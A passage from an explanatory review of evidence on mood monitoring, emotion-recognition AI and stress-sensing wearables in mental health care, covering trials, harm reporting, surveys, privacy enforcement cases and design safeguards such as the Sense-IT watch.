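In eCare for Moods, patients could message a care manager and work through therapy modules, and this extra help, rather than the monitoring, may well explain why they did better. Extra help could also have hidden a harm from monitoring. If daily ratings raised depression scores by one point and the nurse's calls lowered them by one point, the trial would show no effect. A consumer app with the same questions but no nurse would then leave its users slightly worse off.

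In an earlier review, *Distant mood monitoring for depressive and bipolar disorders*, van der Watt, Odendaal and colleagues (2020) tried to separate monitoring from therapy by excluding studies that included psychotherapy or education. They concluded from nine studies that remote monitoring with human support improves depression but not mania. However, none of the three randomised trials among the nine, including MONARCA I, found a significant difference in depression between groups. A controlled study that did find a benefit was not randomised. Several of the other studies had no control group, and some of those followed people who had just left hospital and might have improved anyway.

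The eight trials also differ from most emotion-recognition products. None used EMA in the sense of several prompts a day. Only the Danish system collected passive data (mainly on phone use, social activity, steps and location), and it also collected daily ratings. No trial gave patients a stress score calculated from their pulse. The bipolar trials excluded people in a major mood episode, so their results apply best to patients who were fairly stable when they started.

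### A chatbot with ring data

The MEM-STRESS field study, which Shimgekar and colleagues published in November 2026, is closer to current products. For four weeks, 60 adults with everyday stress talked to a chatbot every other day. Half wore an Oura ring, and their chatbot received descriptions of changes in the ring's data. The other half used a chatbot that remembered only earlier conversations. Both chatbots drew on the same 48 exercises from dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches skills for handling strong emotions.

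Perceived stress, on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 40, fell from 23.9 to 20.5 in the ring group (14.2%) and from 22.4 to 21.6 in the other group (3.6%). The researchers estimated that stress fell by 2.3 points more in the ring group over 12 sessions, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval: 4.8 points more to 0.1 points less). Mood improved during sessions with both chatbots, with no detectable difference between them.

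Even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret, because the researchers did not assign people at random. Participants answered one of two flyers, one of which invited them to try a smart ring. People who wanted a ring may have expected more from the study. The ring group also started with higher stress, and high scores tend to fall on their own. The fall was clearest among women and people with master's degrees, two subgroups in which ring users had started significantly higher. Only one group wore rings, so the study can't separate the effect of the chatbot's memory from that of wearing a ring.

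The study was also too small to settle the question. It had only a 48% chance of detecting a true difference of half a standard deviation, which would be a respectable benefit.

Of the ring users who gave written feedback, 48.1% reported sensor or tracking problems. The ring logged some runs as swimming. The chatbot told one participant that they had slept badly, although they had slept well and the ring had given the night a high score. The system treated any change of 5% or more from a user's own average as real, which may have contributed to errors like this. If someone who usually sleeps eight hours slept well for seven and a half, the system would record a 6% decrease.

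In another case, the data were probably right but the chatbot's interpretation was doubtful. A participant blamed themselves for a few unproductive days. The ring had recorded more activity, less recovery and lower HRV, and the chatbot said it made sense that "your mindset feels more fragile right now". The participant explained that they had spent their energy travelling with a partner. People without such an obvious explanation might have accepted that they were fragile, as some participants did in the experiments on emotion feedback.

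Shimgekar and colleagues closely read 15 of the ring group's conversations and found that the data supported every statement about the body. This check is useful for catching readings a chatbot has invented, but it can't catch a ring that records running as swimming or a chatbot that misinterprets a correct reading. Bodily signals also came up in some conversations when the participant had reported little stress, which could make ordinary variation seem like a problem.

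The study had safeguards that many commercial products lack. The researchers excluded people who reported a mental health diagnosis or substantial distress, and throughout the study they watched conversations and ratings for signs of a crisis. They don't report in their results or ethics sections how often they saw such signs or had to step in. They also didn't follow participants after the four weeks, so they would have missed any habit of worrying about ring data that developed later.

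### Prompts that sensors trigger

MEM-STRESS used sensor data to decide what the chatbot talked about, whereas just-in-time interventions use it to decide when to offer help. Shimgekar and colleagues cite a four-week workplace study by Esther Howe and colleagues (2022) that compared prompts triggered by sensors with prompts on a schedule. Workers completed more stress-reduction exercises when sensors triggered the prompts, but their stress did not fall significantly more.

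These results are compatible because a sensor may detect when people are free to do an exercise but not when they need one. In the earlier worked example, only 37% of a fairly good detector's alerts were right. Even if users of such an app completed every exercise it suggested, 63% of the exercises would go to people who weren't stressed, so the effect on stress could be small.

To find out whether a mistaken prompt upset anyone, researchers would have to ask people about individual prompts, especially the wrong ones. Completion rates and average stress levels would not show this.

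Two newer systems that Shimgekar and colleagues describe also use sensor data to shape what the user reads. MindScape wrote journal prompts based on behaviour that students' phones recorded, and the students' self-reported mood improved over eight weeks. An eight-week study with 16 participants compared HealthGuru, a sleep chatbot that uses ring data, with an ordinary chatbot. A sample that small can easily miss harm. If a system upsets one user in 20, there is a 44% chance that it upsets nobody in a group of 16 (0.95¹⁶), and a 21% chance that it upsets nobody in a group of 30, such as the MEM-STRESS ring users.

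### How often researchers looked for harm

Most studies of mood monitoring have reported little or nothing about harm. *Smartphone-Based Monitoring of Objective and Subjective Data in Affective Disorders* (Dogan, Sander and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 29 articles, only one of which reported any adverse effects. *Adverse Events of Mood Monitoring and Ambulatory Assessment* (Astill Wright, Monk-Cunliffe and colleagues, 2025) found such reports in 15 of 77 studies of people with depression or bipolar disorder. Only two of the 77 stated explicitly that no adverse events had occurred. In the rest, participants may have come to no harm, or researchers may not have asked about it.

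Reviewers also can't always tell a harm from a success. For some studies, van der Watt and colleagues' table of adverse events lists alerts about suicidal thoughts or worsening depression. Those alerts show that the monitoring was detecting illness, as intended.

Astill Wright and colleagues pooled the available figures and estimated that about 4% of participants found monitoring burdensome or stressful (95% confidence interval 2% to 7%) and about 2% said their mood had worsened (1% to 2%). The estimate for worsened mood comes from only four studies, none randomised. The studies that reported adverse events identified them from the reasons people gave for dropping out, so they missed anyone who felt worse but stayed in the study.

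Direct questions can produce much higher numbers. In Kivelä and colleagues' study, 22% of respondents said that the prompts had worsened their mood. The study's respondents had suicidal thoughts, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but part of the gap may exist because they were asked directly.

Astill Wright and colleagues' pooled estimates for serious events, 5% for self-harm and 6% for hospital admission, are even harder to interpret. Many people with severe mood disorders harm themselves or go into hospital without using any app, so only a comparison with similar people who didn't monitor their mood could show whether monitoring contributed.

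In three randomised trials that compared monitoring with a control group, the odds of reporting burden or stress were 3.38 times as high with monitoring (confidence interval 0.61 to 18.80). If 2% of a control group reported burden or stress, the estimate would imply about 6% in the monitoring group, but the interval would be compatible with anything from 1% to 28%. The trials therefore do not show whether monitoring adds no burden or a great deal.

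### What a neutral average can hide

As in the short experiments on reporting feelings, an average near zero can hide harm to a minority. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, monitoring raises the depression scores of 10 people by 4.5 points each and lowers those of the other 90 by half a point each. The average change is zero, so readers of a trial that reported only averages would conclude that monitoring did nothing, though one patient in ten had become noticeably more depressed.

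Researchers could make such harm easier to see by reporting how many people in each group got worse by a clinically important amount. Only 13 of the 77 studies in Astill Wright and colleagues' review reported whether anyone's mood had worsened.

The meta-analysis suggests that monitoring could harm people with paranoia, people whose partners have used monitoring to control them, and people whose only way of coping with depression is to suppress their symptoms, because monitoring keeps directing their attention to those symptoms. None of the eight trials tested these possibilities, and trials that recruit volunteers for monitoring may attract few such people.

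The trials support offering daily or weekly mood ratings, with follow-up by a nurse or coach, to fairly stable patients with mood disorders. On average, such a programme is unlikely to do much harm, though it may not reduce symptoms either. Clinicians cannot assume the same of an app that sends stress alerts from a watch to patients with panic disorder, because none of the eight trials tested anything like it.

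## Surveys, interviews and enforcement cases on privacy and control

The trials of mood monitoring measured symptoms, so they can't show whether patients mind who sees their readings, or what happens when a clinician believes a reading over the patient. Most of the evidence on those questions comes from surveys and interviews, which record people's hopes and fears. Regulators' enforcement cases show what companies have done with mental health data.

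### Hopes and fears about emotion AI in care

In *Emotion AI Use in U.S. Mental Healthcare*, researchers analysed what 395 US adults wrote about software that infers patients' emotions. Respondents' hopes and fears were about much the same things.

| | Hoped-for benefit | Feared harm |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment and treatment | Better assessments, diagnoses and treatments | More inaccurate and biased ones |
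| The patient's voice | Easier disclosure of mental health problems | Less say, and less contact with providers |
| Danger to self or others | Finding people at risk | Wrongly identifying people as dangerous or suicidal |
| What others know | Better understanding of mental health | Misuse of the results, with loss of privacy or of access to good care |

More accurate software would help with the problems in the first and third rows. It would help less with the other two, because a clinician with a perfect emotion detector could still stop asking patients how they feel, and someone else could still misuse the result. Since people answered in their own words, the study shows the range of opinions but not how common each one is.

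Roemmich and Andalibi's *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare* used ratings from the same survey project. One sample of 300 people matched the US population by sex, age and race. The other, of 385 people, consisted of people of colour, people of minority genders and people with mental illness. Participants judged 56 scenarios, which combined 14 purposes, two kinds of data and two settings. In health care, they judged all but one purpose unfavourably.

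In the scenarios, patients had consented and the results stayed confidential, so fear of leaks is unlikely to explain all of the discomfort. People seem to object partly to the inference itself. Their judgements also depended on how much they trusted health care providers with sensitive information. People in the second sample worried more about privacy but were more positive about purposes that could improve support or access to care. Those who have trouble getting care may see both more benefit and more risk in the technology.

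In a separate survey, nearly 600 people rated their comfort with emotion AI in 11 settings, including cars, job interviews and children's toys. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Feeling unheard* (2025), health care got the most favourable ratings, but comfort was low even there. The summary is confusing about race, because it describes minorities as less comfortable than others but people of colour as generally more comfortable than white people, except in settings such as public spaces and job interviews.

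Opinion is more favourable in some smaller groups. SFU's *Pressing need for ethical and regulatory oversight of therapeutic voice AI* describes a survey of 13 clinicians, ethicists, patients and others, in which 10 of them (77%) supported using voice AI to improve patients' outcomes. Naming a benefit in the question may have encouraged agreement, and the sample is too small to generalise from.

Nazanin Andalibi, a University of Michigan researcher who has called for regulation of emotion AI, co-wrote much of the research on public attitudes. That doesn't make the results wrong, but agreement among these papers shouldn't count as independent confirmation, especially when they use answers from the same survey.

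### What 102 patients, caregivers and professionals said

*Stakeholder Perspectives on Humanistic Implementation of Computer Perception in Health Care* (Kostick-Quenet, 2026) reports interviews about "computer perception", meaning tools that continuously collect data on behaviour and the body and infer a person's state from them. Between January and August 2023, researchers interviewed 20 adolescents, 20 caregivers, 20 clinicians, 21 developers and 21 scholars of ethics, law, policy or philosophy. Nine of the adolescents had no diagnosis or symptoms. The table covers three of the interviewees' concerns and shows how many people in each group raised each one.

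| | Privacy | Whether the tools can be trusted | Harm to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adolescents (20) | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Caregivers (20) | 20 | 15 | 18 |
| Clinicians (20) | 17 | 15 | 16 |
| Developers (21) | 16 | 17 | 9 |
| Scholars (21) | 19 | 17 | 18 |

The interviewers asked about privacy directly, so the high numbers in the first column don't mean that people thought of it unprompted. The counts also include anyone who made even one relevant remark, however mild. The gap between adolescents and caregivers on harm could mean that the adolescents were less worried, or only that they said less to an adult researcher. Both groups came from a study testing such tools, which probably left out families who strongly disliked the idea.

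Participants pointed out that some people turn their distress inward, so a sensor that measures outward signs would miss it. Patients worried that software would draw conclusions from a passing signal instead of a longer trend. Scholars and clinicians feared that clinicians would stop checking the software's output and lose some of their own skill.

Clinicians also worried about both kinds of error. A missed decline could leave a patient unprotected, while too many false alarms could lead staff to ignore the system. Some wondered whether a court might one day hold them liable for not using it. Another concern was that patients who expect a phone to report how they are doing will get less practice at describing their own experiences.

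Many patients and caregivers were comfortable with clinicians using the data for treatment but concerned about how others might use it. Some participants thought patients might agree to monitoring only because they feared losing access to care. Others warned that people with psychosis could experience constant tracking as surveillance. The interviews were about what the tools might do, so they don't show how often these harms have occurred.

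### When the reading contradicts the patient

Suppose the teacher with the smartwatch tells her therapist that she has had a good week, but the watch's summary shows high stress every afternoon. The therapist could ask about the afternoons and learn that she has been rehearsing the school play, which she loves, or could decide that she lacks insight or is hiding something. If she objects, the therapist may take her irritation as further evidence. She could end up on a higher dose of medication, or her husband could start checking the app before he believes her.

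In the reverse case, she says she can hardly cope, but the watch shows her as calm because she has started a beta-blocker, which slows the heart. A therapist who trusts the watch might tell her she is improving and put off the next appointment. This mistake is probably the more dangerous one, because she asked for help and didn't get it.

Philosophers call it epistemic injustice when a person's account gets less credit than it deserves, for instance because of a prejudice about people like her. Some of Kostick-Quenet's participants expected this to be a particular problem in mental health care, where people already doubt what patients say about themselves. Caregivers wanted a parent's instinct about a child to count at least as much as sensor data. That would keep parents' views from being discounted, but if an adolescent felt fine, her parent's instinct and the sensor data could both count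 against her own account.

There is only indirect evidence that clinicians or relatives believe a device's reading over what a patient says. Experiments show that people sometimes defer to a device about their own feelings, but these experiments don't show how often clinicians or relatives defer to one about a patient's feelings.

Some inventors plan for the AI's reading to take priority over what patients say. In *Patent Applications as Glimpses into the Sociotechnical Imaginary*, Karizat, Vinson and colleagues analysed 58 US patent applications for emotion AI in mental health. The applications commonly described sensor data as more objective than patients' own accounts. One referred to its data as "human-independent, less subjective", and another called patients with mental illness potentially unreliable because they miss appointments. Some inventors planned to combine readings with self-reports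 but didn't make clear how much weight each would get.

These patent applications show what inventors hoped to build, and many may never become products. Applicants have reasons to describe an invention broadly and emphasise the problem it would solve, and US law doesn't require them to discuss possible harms. Developers often test such systems against self-reports, even though the applications treat self-reports as less objective.

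The best argument for a second source is that some patients can't say how they feel, or don't dare to. Many people who die by suicide never told a clinician about their suicidal thoughts. A child or someone with alexithymia may not have the words to describe their feelings. The US adults in the open-ended survey hoped emotion AI would make disclosure easier and find people at risk of harming themselves.

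An invented example shows how much a second source could add. Of 1,000 patients, 100 are distressed, and 30 of them say they are well. Among the other 900, only 1% say they are distressed. The software flags 80% of distressed patients and 15% of the rest, the same generous figures as in the earlier stress-alert example.

| | Distressed | Not distressed |
|---|---|---|
| Says "well", flagged | 24 | 134 |
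| Says "well", not flagged | 6 | 757 |
| Says "distressed", flagged | 56 | 1 |
| Says "distressed", not flagged | 14 | 8 |

About 3% of people who say they are well are distressed (30 of 921). Among those the software also flags, the share rises to 15% (24 of 158). The flag is useful because it identifies 24 of the 30 people who are hiding their distress. But a clinician who believed the flag over the patient would be wrong 85% of the time, so a flag justifies asking another question rather than rejecting the patient's answer.

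Nearly two-thirds (14 of 22) of the patients who report distress but are not flagged by the software really are distressed. A clinician who trusted the software in these cases would turn away 14 people in need to avoid seeing eight who were not.

The example assumes that patients and software make mistakes independently. If the people who hide distress also show little of it in their faces or voices, the software will catch fewer than 24. The example also assumes that someone could check for distress without relying on the patient's own report.

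A patient may also be able to talk about something but choose not to. In interview excerpts from the preprint *Stakeholder Perspectives on Humanistic Implementation of Computer Perception in Healthcare* (2025), a clinician said that in therapy the patient "always has agency to talk or not talk", and thought that choosing what to share was a meaningful part of the process. A patient said, "I don't really want to share things right now." A sensor can't tell this patient from one who wants help but can't ask for it. Clinicians may reasonably accept the intrusion of sensing what a patient has chosen not to share when someone's life is at risk, but it is harder to justify for an ordinary bad week.

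### Why an inferred emotion is private even when raw data are secure

Suppose an app analyses a patient's voice entirely on her phone, encrypts the recordings and deletes them after a minute. Every two weeks it sends her clinic one line, such as "probable low mood on nine days of 14". The clinic now has information about her that she never chose to give, even though nobody has stolen or leaked a recording. If the clinic passes the line on to an insurer, the insurer doesn't need the recordings. She may never find out that the line exists, so she may be unable to correct it if it is wrong.

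Researchers who work on privacy for emotion AI mostly protect the input data, such as faces, speech or brain recordings, rather than the emotions inferred from it. Chowdhary, Ingber and Andalibi (2025), in *Technical Solutions to Emotion AI's Privacy Harms*, reviewed 62 technical papers published from 2019 to 2024. Developers described the input data as sensitive in 39 papers but considered the nature of the inferred emotions in only six. Twenty-one papers treated privacy as a matter of data security, and 13 treated it as an obstacle to collecting enough data.

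The most common method for preventing exposure of the data was federated learning, which trains a shared model on many people's devices without collecting their raw data in one place. This reduces the damage a hacker could do to a central database, but it doesn't limit what the finished model infers about a patient or who receives the result. Other developers altered the data to hide a person's identity, age or sex while leaving the emotion detectable. Only two of the 62 papers described ways to stop software from detecting emotion, and only one included a study of what users were willing to share.

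The review by Chowdhary and colleagues shows that "privacy-preserving" often has a narrow meaning in this field, and a patient who sees the phrase in an app's description could easily assume it means more. Chowdhary and colleagues reviewed published papers and didn't interview developers, who may think about privacy more broadly than they write about it. A paper on encryption can also be good work without solving every other problem.

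Chowdhary and colleagues recommend the theory of contextual integrity, which holds that sharing information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting in which people gave it. A patient who tells her therapist about a panic attack expects the therapist to remember it, but she doesn't expect her employer to ever hear about it. Under this theory, sending that information to her employer would violate her privacy even if the transfer were secure.

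An app can infer feelings from a patient's face and voice at home all week, and it produces a record that is easy to copy. Therapists have always made such inferences, and patients expect it, but therapists do so during an appointment, when the patient knows someone is watching and can respond. One scholar in the computer perception interviews questioned whether clinicians should receive sensitive information from patients' private lives that is unrelated to their health.

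More accurate software wouldn't remove the objection either. Grill and Andalibi (2022) interviewed social media users for *Attitudes and Folk Theories of Data Subjects on Transparency and Accuracy*. Many found accurate inferences about their emotions uncomfortable, and some saw them as a threat to their agency. Andalibi and Buss interviewed 13 other users for *The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media*, and one compared emotional data to "therapist notes". Patients might feel differently about a therapist than about a social media company, but both studies suggest that people want some control over who knows how they feel.

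Andalibi and Buss cite a UK survey in which 30.6% of people were comfortable with emotion recognition if nobody could link the data to them, but only 8.2% were comfortable if someone could. Anonymity is of little use in treatment because a clinician has to know whose reading it is.

The patent applications show how widely inventors might share such inferences. Some alerts would go to the person being monitored, but most would go to people with power over her, such as health care providers or the police. In one application, a relative could press an "IMPROVE mood" button in an app to trigger conversations and other content meant to cheer up an older person. In another, the system would alert the police so that they could respond early to someone in crisis or direct that person to community services. This might spare some people an involuntary hospital stay, but a software error might also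 send police officers to someone's home.

### What companies have done with mental health data

The best-documented misuse involves advertising. In March 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced a settlement with BetterHelp, an online counselling service. BetterHelp had given people a questionnaire about their mental health when they signed up, and had promised to keep such information private. The FTC alleged that it nonetheless gave email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising.

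To find new customers, BetterHelp told Facebook which people had been in therapy before, so that Facebook could show adverts to similar people. The company did not admit wrongdoing, but it agreed to stop sharing health data for advertising and to pay $7.8 million, which went to refunds for customers.

The FTC brought a similar case in April 2024 against Cerebral, an online mental health provider. The FTC alleged that tracking tools on Cerebral's website and apps had sent data on nearly 3.2 million people to companies including LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok. The data included names, medical and prescription histories, and insurance details. Cerebral had also sent more than 6,000 patients postcards without envelopes, printed with their names and wording that seemed to reveal their diagnosis.

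Cerebral agreed to pay more than $7 million, but about $5.1 million of that was for refunds to customers who had trouble cancelling their subscriptions, which had little to do with privacy. The FTC imposed a $10 million penalty but suspended $8 million of it because the company couldn't afford more. The remaining $2 million comes to about 63 cents for each person whose data Cerebral had shared.

Both cases concerned questionnaires, account details and medical records, not emotions that software inferred from a face, voice or pulse. They show that companies in this business have passed on intimate data despite their promises, through ordinary advertising tools that could transmit a stress score just as easily. They aren't evidence that companies have misused inferred emotions. The cases also illustrate contextual integrity, since an email address is hardly secret but reveals a great deal when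 a company shares it in a list of people seeking therapy.

In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints (well over half a million euros) for using software to estimate callers' emotional state from recorded customer service calls. The bank used the results to help decide whom to call back. The authority found that the bank had not properly told customers about the analysis and had no valid legal basis for it. The case did not involve a leak of the recordings to outsiders.

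Use by insurers and employers is still mainly a feared harm rather than a documented one. In the US survey, people worried that emotion AI at work could cost them their jobs or add to stigma, and some expected to hide their feelings or quit. Participants in the computer perception interviews feared that others would use patients' data for discriminatory profiling. Kostick-Quenet and colleagues found in earlier research that many patients and caregivers who trust existing protections overestimate how far US health privacy law covers such data.

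The lack of recorded cases is only weak reassurance, because an applicant who is turned down for a job or an insurance policy seldom learns the reason and would have little chance of discovering that an emotion score had contributed. The BetterHelp and Cerebral cases were easier to detect, since BetterHelp's customers could have noticed adverts and outsiders could inspect the tracking tools on Cerebral's website.

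## Safeguards in the design of studies and products

The FTC acted against BetterHelp and Cerebral after their users' data had reached advertisers. Designers can act earlier, when they decide what a product measures, what it shows the user and when someone should switch it off. Researchers and standards bodies have published a lot of advice on these decisions, but much of it is untested.

### Checklists and standards

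Behnke and colleagues (2024) wrote a checklist for researchers who study emotion with wearables. It covers 33 risks in four domains (participants' experience, privacy, data management, and access and usability), and 26 judges rated the risks. Such ratings show what experts worry about, but not whether using the checklist reduces harm. According to Fordham University's summary of her talk on the same domains, Celia Fisher is also concerned that wearables may make it normal for young and vulnerable people to quantify themselves.

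Companies were the main audience for the 12 guidelines that Hernandez, Lovejoy and colleagues, in *Guidelines for Assessing and Minimizing Risks of Emotion Recognition Applications*, published in 2021. Most of the team worked at Microsoft. They group the guidelines under four factors that affect risk:

- Communication: designers don't present a prediction as the truth about a feeling.
- Consent: people opt in, can explain in their own words what they agreed to, and can refuse without losing anything important.
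- Calibration: developers train models on people like the intended users and report results by group.
- Contingency: users can delete readings and complain to someone accountable, and the software detects data unlike those it was trained on.

Mohammad's ethics sheet is broader, with 50 considerations. The first is whether anyone should build these systems, a question he leaves open. Another is users' ability to contest a result. He also warns about "ethics washing".

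The engineering association IEEE addressed similar concerns in its technical *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2024), which gives guidance on developing, deploying and retiring systems that imitate aspects of empathy. According to the IEEE P7014 Working Group, these include systems that identify or quantify emotions, so a watch that estimates stress would be covered.

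IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy*, an extension approved in February 2026, covers general-purpose AI marketed as a companion, assistant or similar partner. It could apply to a chatbot that discusses data from a user's smart ring, but would not apply to a watch that only vibrates. About 70 people worked on its 29 recommendations, which Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions* summarises. They cover emotional dependency, manipulation and crises, and include not overstating what a system understands.

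Both documents are voluntary, so companies can ignore them. McStay, who chaired the group that wrote the 2026 extension, asks in *Emulated Empathy* (2025) whether a voluntary standard can counter the risks at all. *Soft Law for Unintentional Empathy* (2025) argues that such standards can complement binding law and give research ethics committees the detailed guidance they need.

### Measures against error

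Hernandez and colleagues' calibration guidelines imply that developers should test a stress watch on patients like those who will wear it, and report errors for each group. The case for this is strong because models often did much worse on new people and tasks. But such testing takes a lot of data. If a watch misses 4 of 20 distressed moments among patients on beta-blockers, the measured miss rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 44%. With 40 misses in 200 moments, the interval narrows to about 15% to 26%, though this is too narrow if a few patients supplied most of the moments.

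If patients are distressed at one prompt in ten, the developer needs 2,000 answered prompts to collect 200 distressed moments. At four prompts a day and 72% completion, this requires about 25 patients to take part for four weeks in each group the developer wants to report on. Better evidence about error therefore requires patients to do more labelling.

A simpler safeguard is to name each score after what the sensor detects. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a stress-management app could report a change in physiology and let users interpret it, rather than calling them "stressed". For faces, they prefer "downturned mouth" to "sad person". With the same approach, a system would accurately label a depressed patient's polite smile as a smile rather than as happiness.

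The experiment that described the same skin signal as either "stressed" or "alert and engaged" indirectly supports the advice to use neutral wording, because the description changed what people thought they felt. It didn't test whether neutral wording helps patients over weeks of use. "Arousal" is an awkward word to show on a watch, since many people will take it to mean sexual arousal. "Your heart is beating faster than usual for you" is longer but clearer.

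Neutral wording leaves the interpretation to the user, which may be hard for someone with alexithymia. The software can also still store a stress estimate that the user never sees. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that sharing the data could still harm the user's privacy or lead to discrimination.

Developers could also show how uncertain a reading is, but a model can be 95% confident in a label that doesn't fit the person. Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, separates uncertainty in observers' labels that shrinks as more observers give their opinion from uncertainty that remains because people read the same expression differently.

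If half of all observers would call a clip angry and half would call it sad, a developer who asks only three of them will get a unanimous answer a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³), and the clip will enter the training data as a clear case. Asking 300 observers would reveal the split, but not what the person in the clip felt. A confidence figure on a watch would need an explanation of what it refers to, which few users are likely to read on a small screen. The earlier test of a working emotion detector showed that more explanation doesn't reliably help either.

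### Measures against reactivity and burden

Comparing sensor-triggered prompts with randomly timed ones can show whether the sensor adds anything to an ordinary reminder. Schwerdtfeger, Tatschl and Rominger (2025), in *Effectiveness of 2 Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Reducing Stress*, tested this in two trials, with 60 and 50 people, mostly students. For a day, a heart sensor measured how each person's heart rate variability (HRV) changed with movement. Over the next three days, it triggered a prompt when HRV had been clearly lower than movement would predict for 13 of the previous 28 minutes. Other prompts came at random times. After each prompt, participants rated their stress before and after a one-minute breathing or attention exercise.

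Participants felt slightly less stressed after the exercises, and the drop was about the same whether the prompts came from the sensor or at random. In the first trial, average stress fell from 2.23 to 2.11 on a five-point scale. Without the random prompts, the researchers could easily have credited the sensor with the improvement.

Heart rate variability (HRV) rose more after the sensor's prompts, but those prompts came when HRV was unusually low and likely to recover anyway. Every prompt led to an exercise, so the trials can't show how much HRV would have recovered without the exercise. A better design would sometimes withhold the prompt when the sensor detects low HRV.

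Researchers also need a group without prompts, like the one in Franzen and Lenferink's study of bereaved adults, to find out whether monitoring itself affects people. *Adaptive Just-in-Time Intervention to Reduce Everyday Stress Responses*, the protocol for a trial with 213 participants, describes a control group whose participants get general advice on stress and also monitor themselves intensively. The trial can therefore test the timely support, but comparing the groups won't reveal harm from monitoring if it upsets both equally.

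With planned missing items, the app shortens each questionnaire by showing a random selection of the questions. Arslan and colleagues did this in their diary study, though they didn't test whether it keeps patients answering for months. At four seconds an item, showing the Dutch students 6 random items out of 18 would have cut each questionnaire from 72 seconds to about 24. A student who answered all 340 questionnaires would still have answered each item about 113 times. But any two items would have appeared together only about 33 times, so researchers would know much less about how items such as fatigue and irritability are related in one person.

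Designers can also limit how often a device interrupts. Schwerdtfeger and colleagues blocked further sensor-triggered prompts for an hour after each one, which still allowed about 12 in a 12-hour study day. They did not compare this limit with a lower or higher one. Pauses are also sensible, especially during a bereavement or an exam week, but a pause that begins when someone feels worse leaves a gap when a therapist might want data.

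Payment may make frequent prompts feel fairer, but it is an option more for studies than for products. It can also tempt people to keep going when they would rather stop. Researchers can reduce that pressure by paying participants for the time they have spent, even if they leave early.

### Measures against undue influence

Inoshita argues that the person who has an emotion should have the final say about what it means. Besides the statistics, this argument needs the moral premise that a system shouldn't have the authority to decide something it can't recover. The statistics concern disagreement between observers, so they don't prove that people always understand their own feelings. The person's account deserves more weight because she knows more of the context, such as whether she was arguing or rehearsing a play.

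Shimgekar and colleagues instructed a chatbot to give the user's account precedence, which is simple to do, but they didn't compare chatbots with and without that instruction. Inoshita describes an earlier proposal by Kim (2026) to let users override an emotion label and have the software hold back when its uncertainty was too high. Kim tested the proposal only in simulations, which can show that the mechanism runs but not whether people in distress would use it.

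Giving users a right to correct an app's readings also creates work for them. In the earlier example of stress alerts, a fairly good detector sent about eight false alerts a day. A user who corrected all of them would be labelling more often than the Dutch students did. If the app let her hide the score altogether, doing so would take one tap and would also keep the score from swaying her own rating. An app that shows the score can avoid swaying her rating by asking for it first.

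People often agree to monitoring before they know what it's like, so a clinic could ask for consent again after a week or two, once the patient has seen some readings. For emotional AI, *Feeling Machines* (2025) recommends telling users at the start of each interaction, and regularly afterwards, that they are dealing with a machine that has no feelings, with stronger notices in mental health care. These are proposals, and notices that appear too often may become one more thing for users to dismiss.

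Clinicians can catch some errors by reviewing alerts, but Hernandez and colleagues warn that a computer's output can sway experts too. Reviewing alerts also takes time. If 30 patients each had 13 alerts a day, a clinician spending one minute on each alert would need six and a half hours to review all 390. The nurses in the Danish trials had less to read because they reviewed daily ratings instead of stress alerts.

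Any system used to ask people about distress needs a plan for responding to those who report it. Kivelä and colleagues used safety plans but didn't compare people with and without one, and withholding a plan to test its effect would be hard to justify.

### Lessons from a watch used alongside therapy

Sense-IT is a smartwatch app that alerts patients when their heart rate rises well above their usual level. Therapists in the Netherlands have tried it with forensic outpatients, people in treatment because they have committed violence or are at high risk of doing so. The alerts are meant to help patients notice their body tensing and step away before they lose their temper.

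The history of the Sense-IT app shows how designers trade false alerts against missed distress. *Development of a Wearable Biocueing App (Sense-IT) Among Forensic Psychiatric Outpatients* describes an early test with six therapists and two patients, in which the app sent a message when heart rate was more than two standard deviations above the wearer's baseline. For someone with an average of 80 beats per minute and a standard deviation of 7, the threshold would be 94 beats per minute.

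*Exploring the effects of a wearable biocueing app (Sense-IT)* (ter Harmsel, Noordzij and colleagues, 2023) describes the next trial, in which the researchers checked the settings after every three participants and adjusted them when people complained of too many notifications. They eventually widened each level by half and sent alerts only at the top two levels above baseline. If each level originally spanned one standard deviation, the same wearer would now get an alert at about 122 beats per minute (80 + 4 × 7 × 1.5). A heart rate of 100 during anger would have triggered an alert in the early version but not in the later one. The researchers also limited alerts to times when the wearer was sitting still or walking.

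The trial had several other safeguards. Patients had at least a week to decide, and researchers told them that refusing would have no consequences. The app kept its data on the phone, and patients could switch it off and write their own supportive message. People with acute psychosis or mania, a high suicide risk or a severe addiction could not take part. But the patient's therapist attended the first appointment, which may reassure some people and make it harder for others to say no.

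The 25 patients reported less aggression after four weeks, and three-quarters said the watch had made them more aware of their bodies. They were in therapy throughout, which could explain the fall in aggression. When ter Harmsel and colleagues compared the two weeks with alerts to the periods before and after, they found no significant effect for the group and a benefit for only two patients. Reasons for dropping out included added stress from taking part.

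The researchers had planned to start the alerts on a randomly chosen day, which would have made the comparison more convincing, but they dropped the plan because it didn't fit patients' schedules.

*Alcohol Use Disorder in the Age of Technology* describes a smaller study in which ten college women with problem drinking wore a wristband for a week, then each agreed on a personal stress threshold with a counsellor. In interviews, seven of the ten said the wristband and its app helped them drink less riskily. These reports are a reason to try the method with more people, but they are too few to show that the alerts worked.

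### A safety plan from pilot to withdrawal

Suppose a clinic wants to offer a stress-alert watch to 20 patients with anxiety, including the teacher from the earlier examples. The plan below combines measures from the studies above. Nobody has tested the combination, and the clinic would have to justify the limits it chose.

| Stage | What the clinic does | When it stops or changes course |
|---|---|---|
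| Before the pilot | Checks the watch's accuracy in similar patients; agrees a crisis plan with each patient; a staff member other than the therapist asks for consent | No pilot without accuracy data from similar patients, or without staff to follow the crisis plan |
| Weeks 1–2 | The watch records but shows nothing; patients answer four short prompts a day at random times | No alerts if readings don't rise with reported distress across the group |
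| Weeks 3–6 | Asks for consent again; sends alerts for a random half of high readings, with at most three high readings a day counted | Any patient can stop at once; the clinic pauses the pilot if three patients say alerts make them feel worse |
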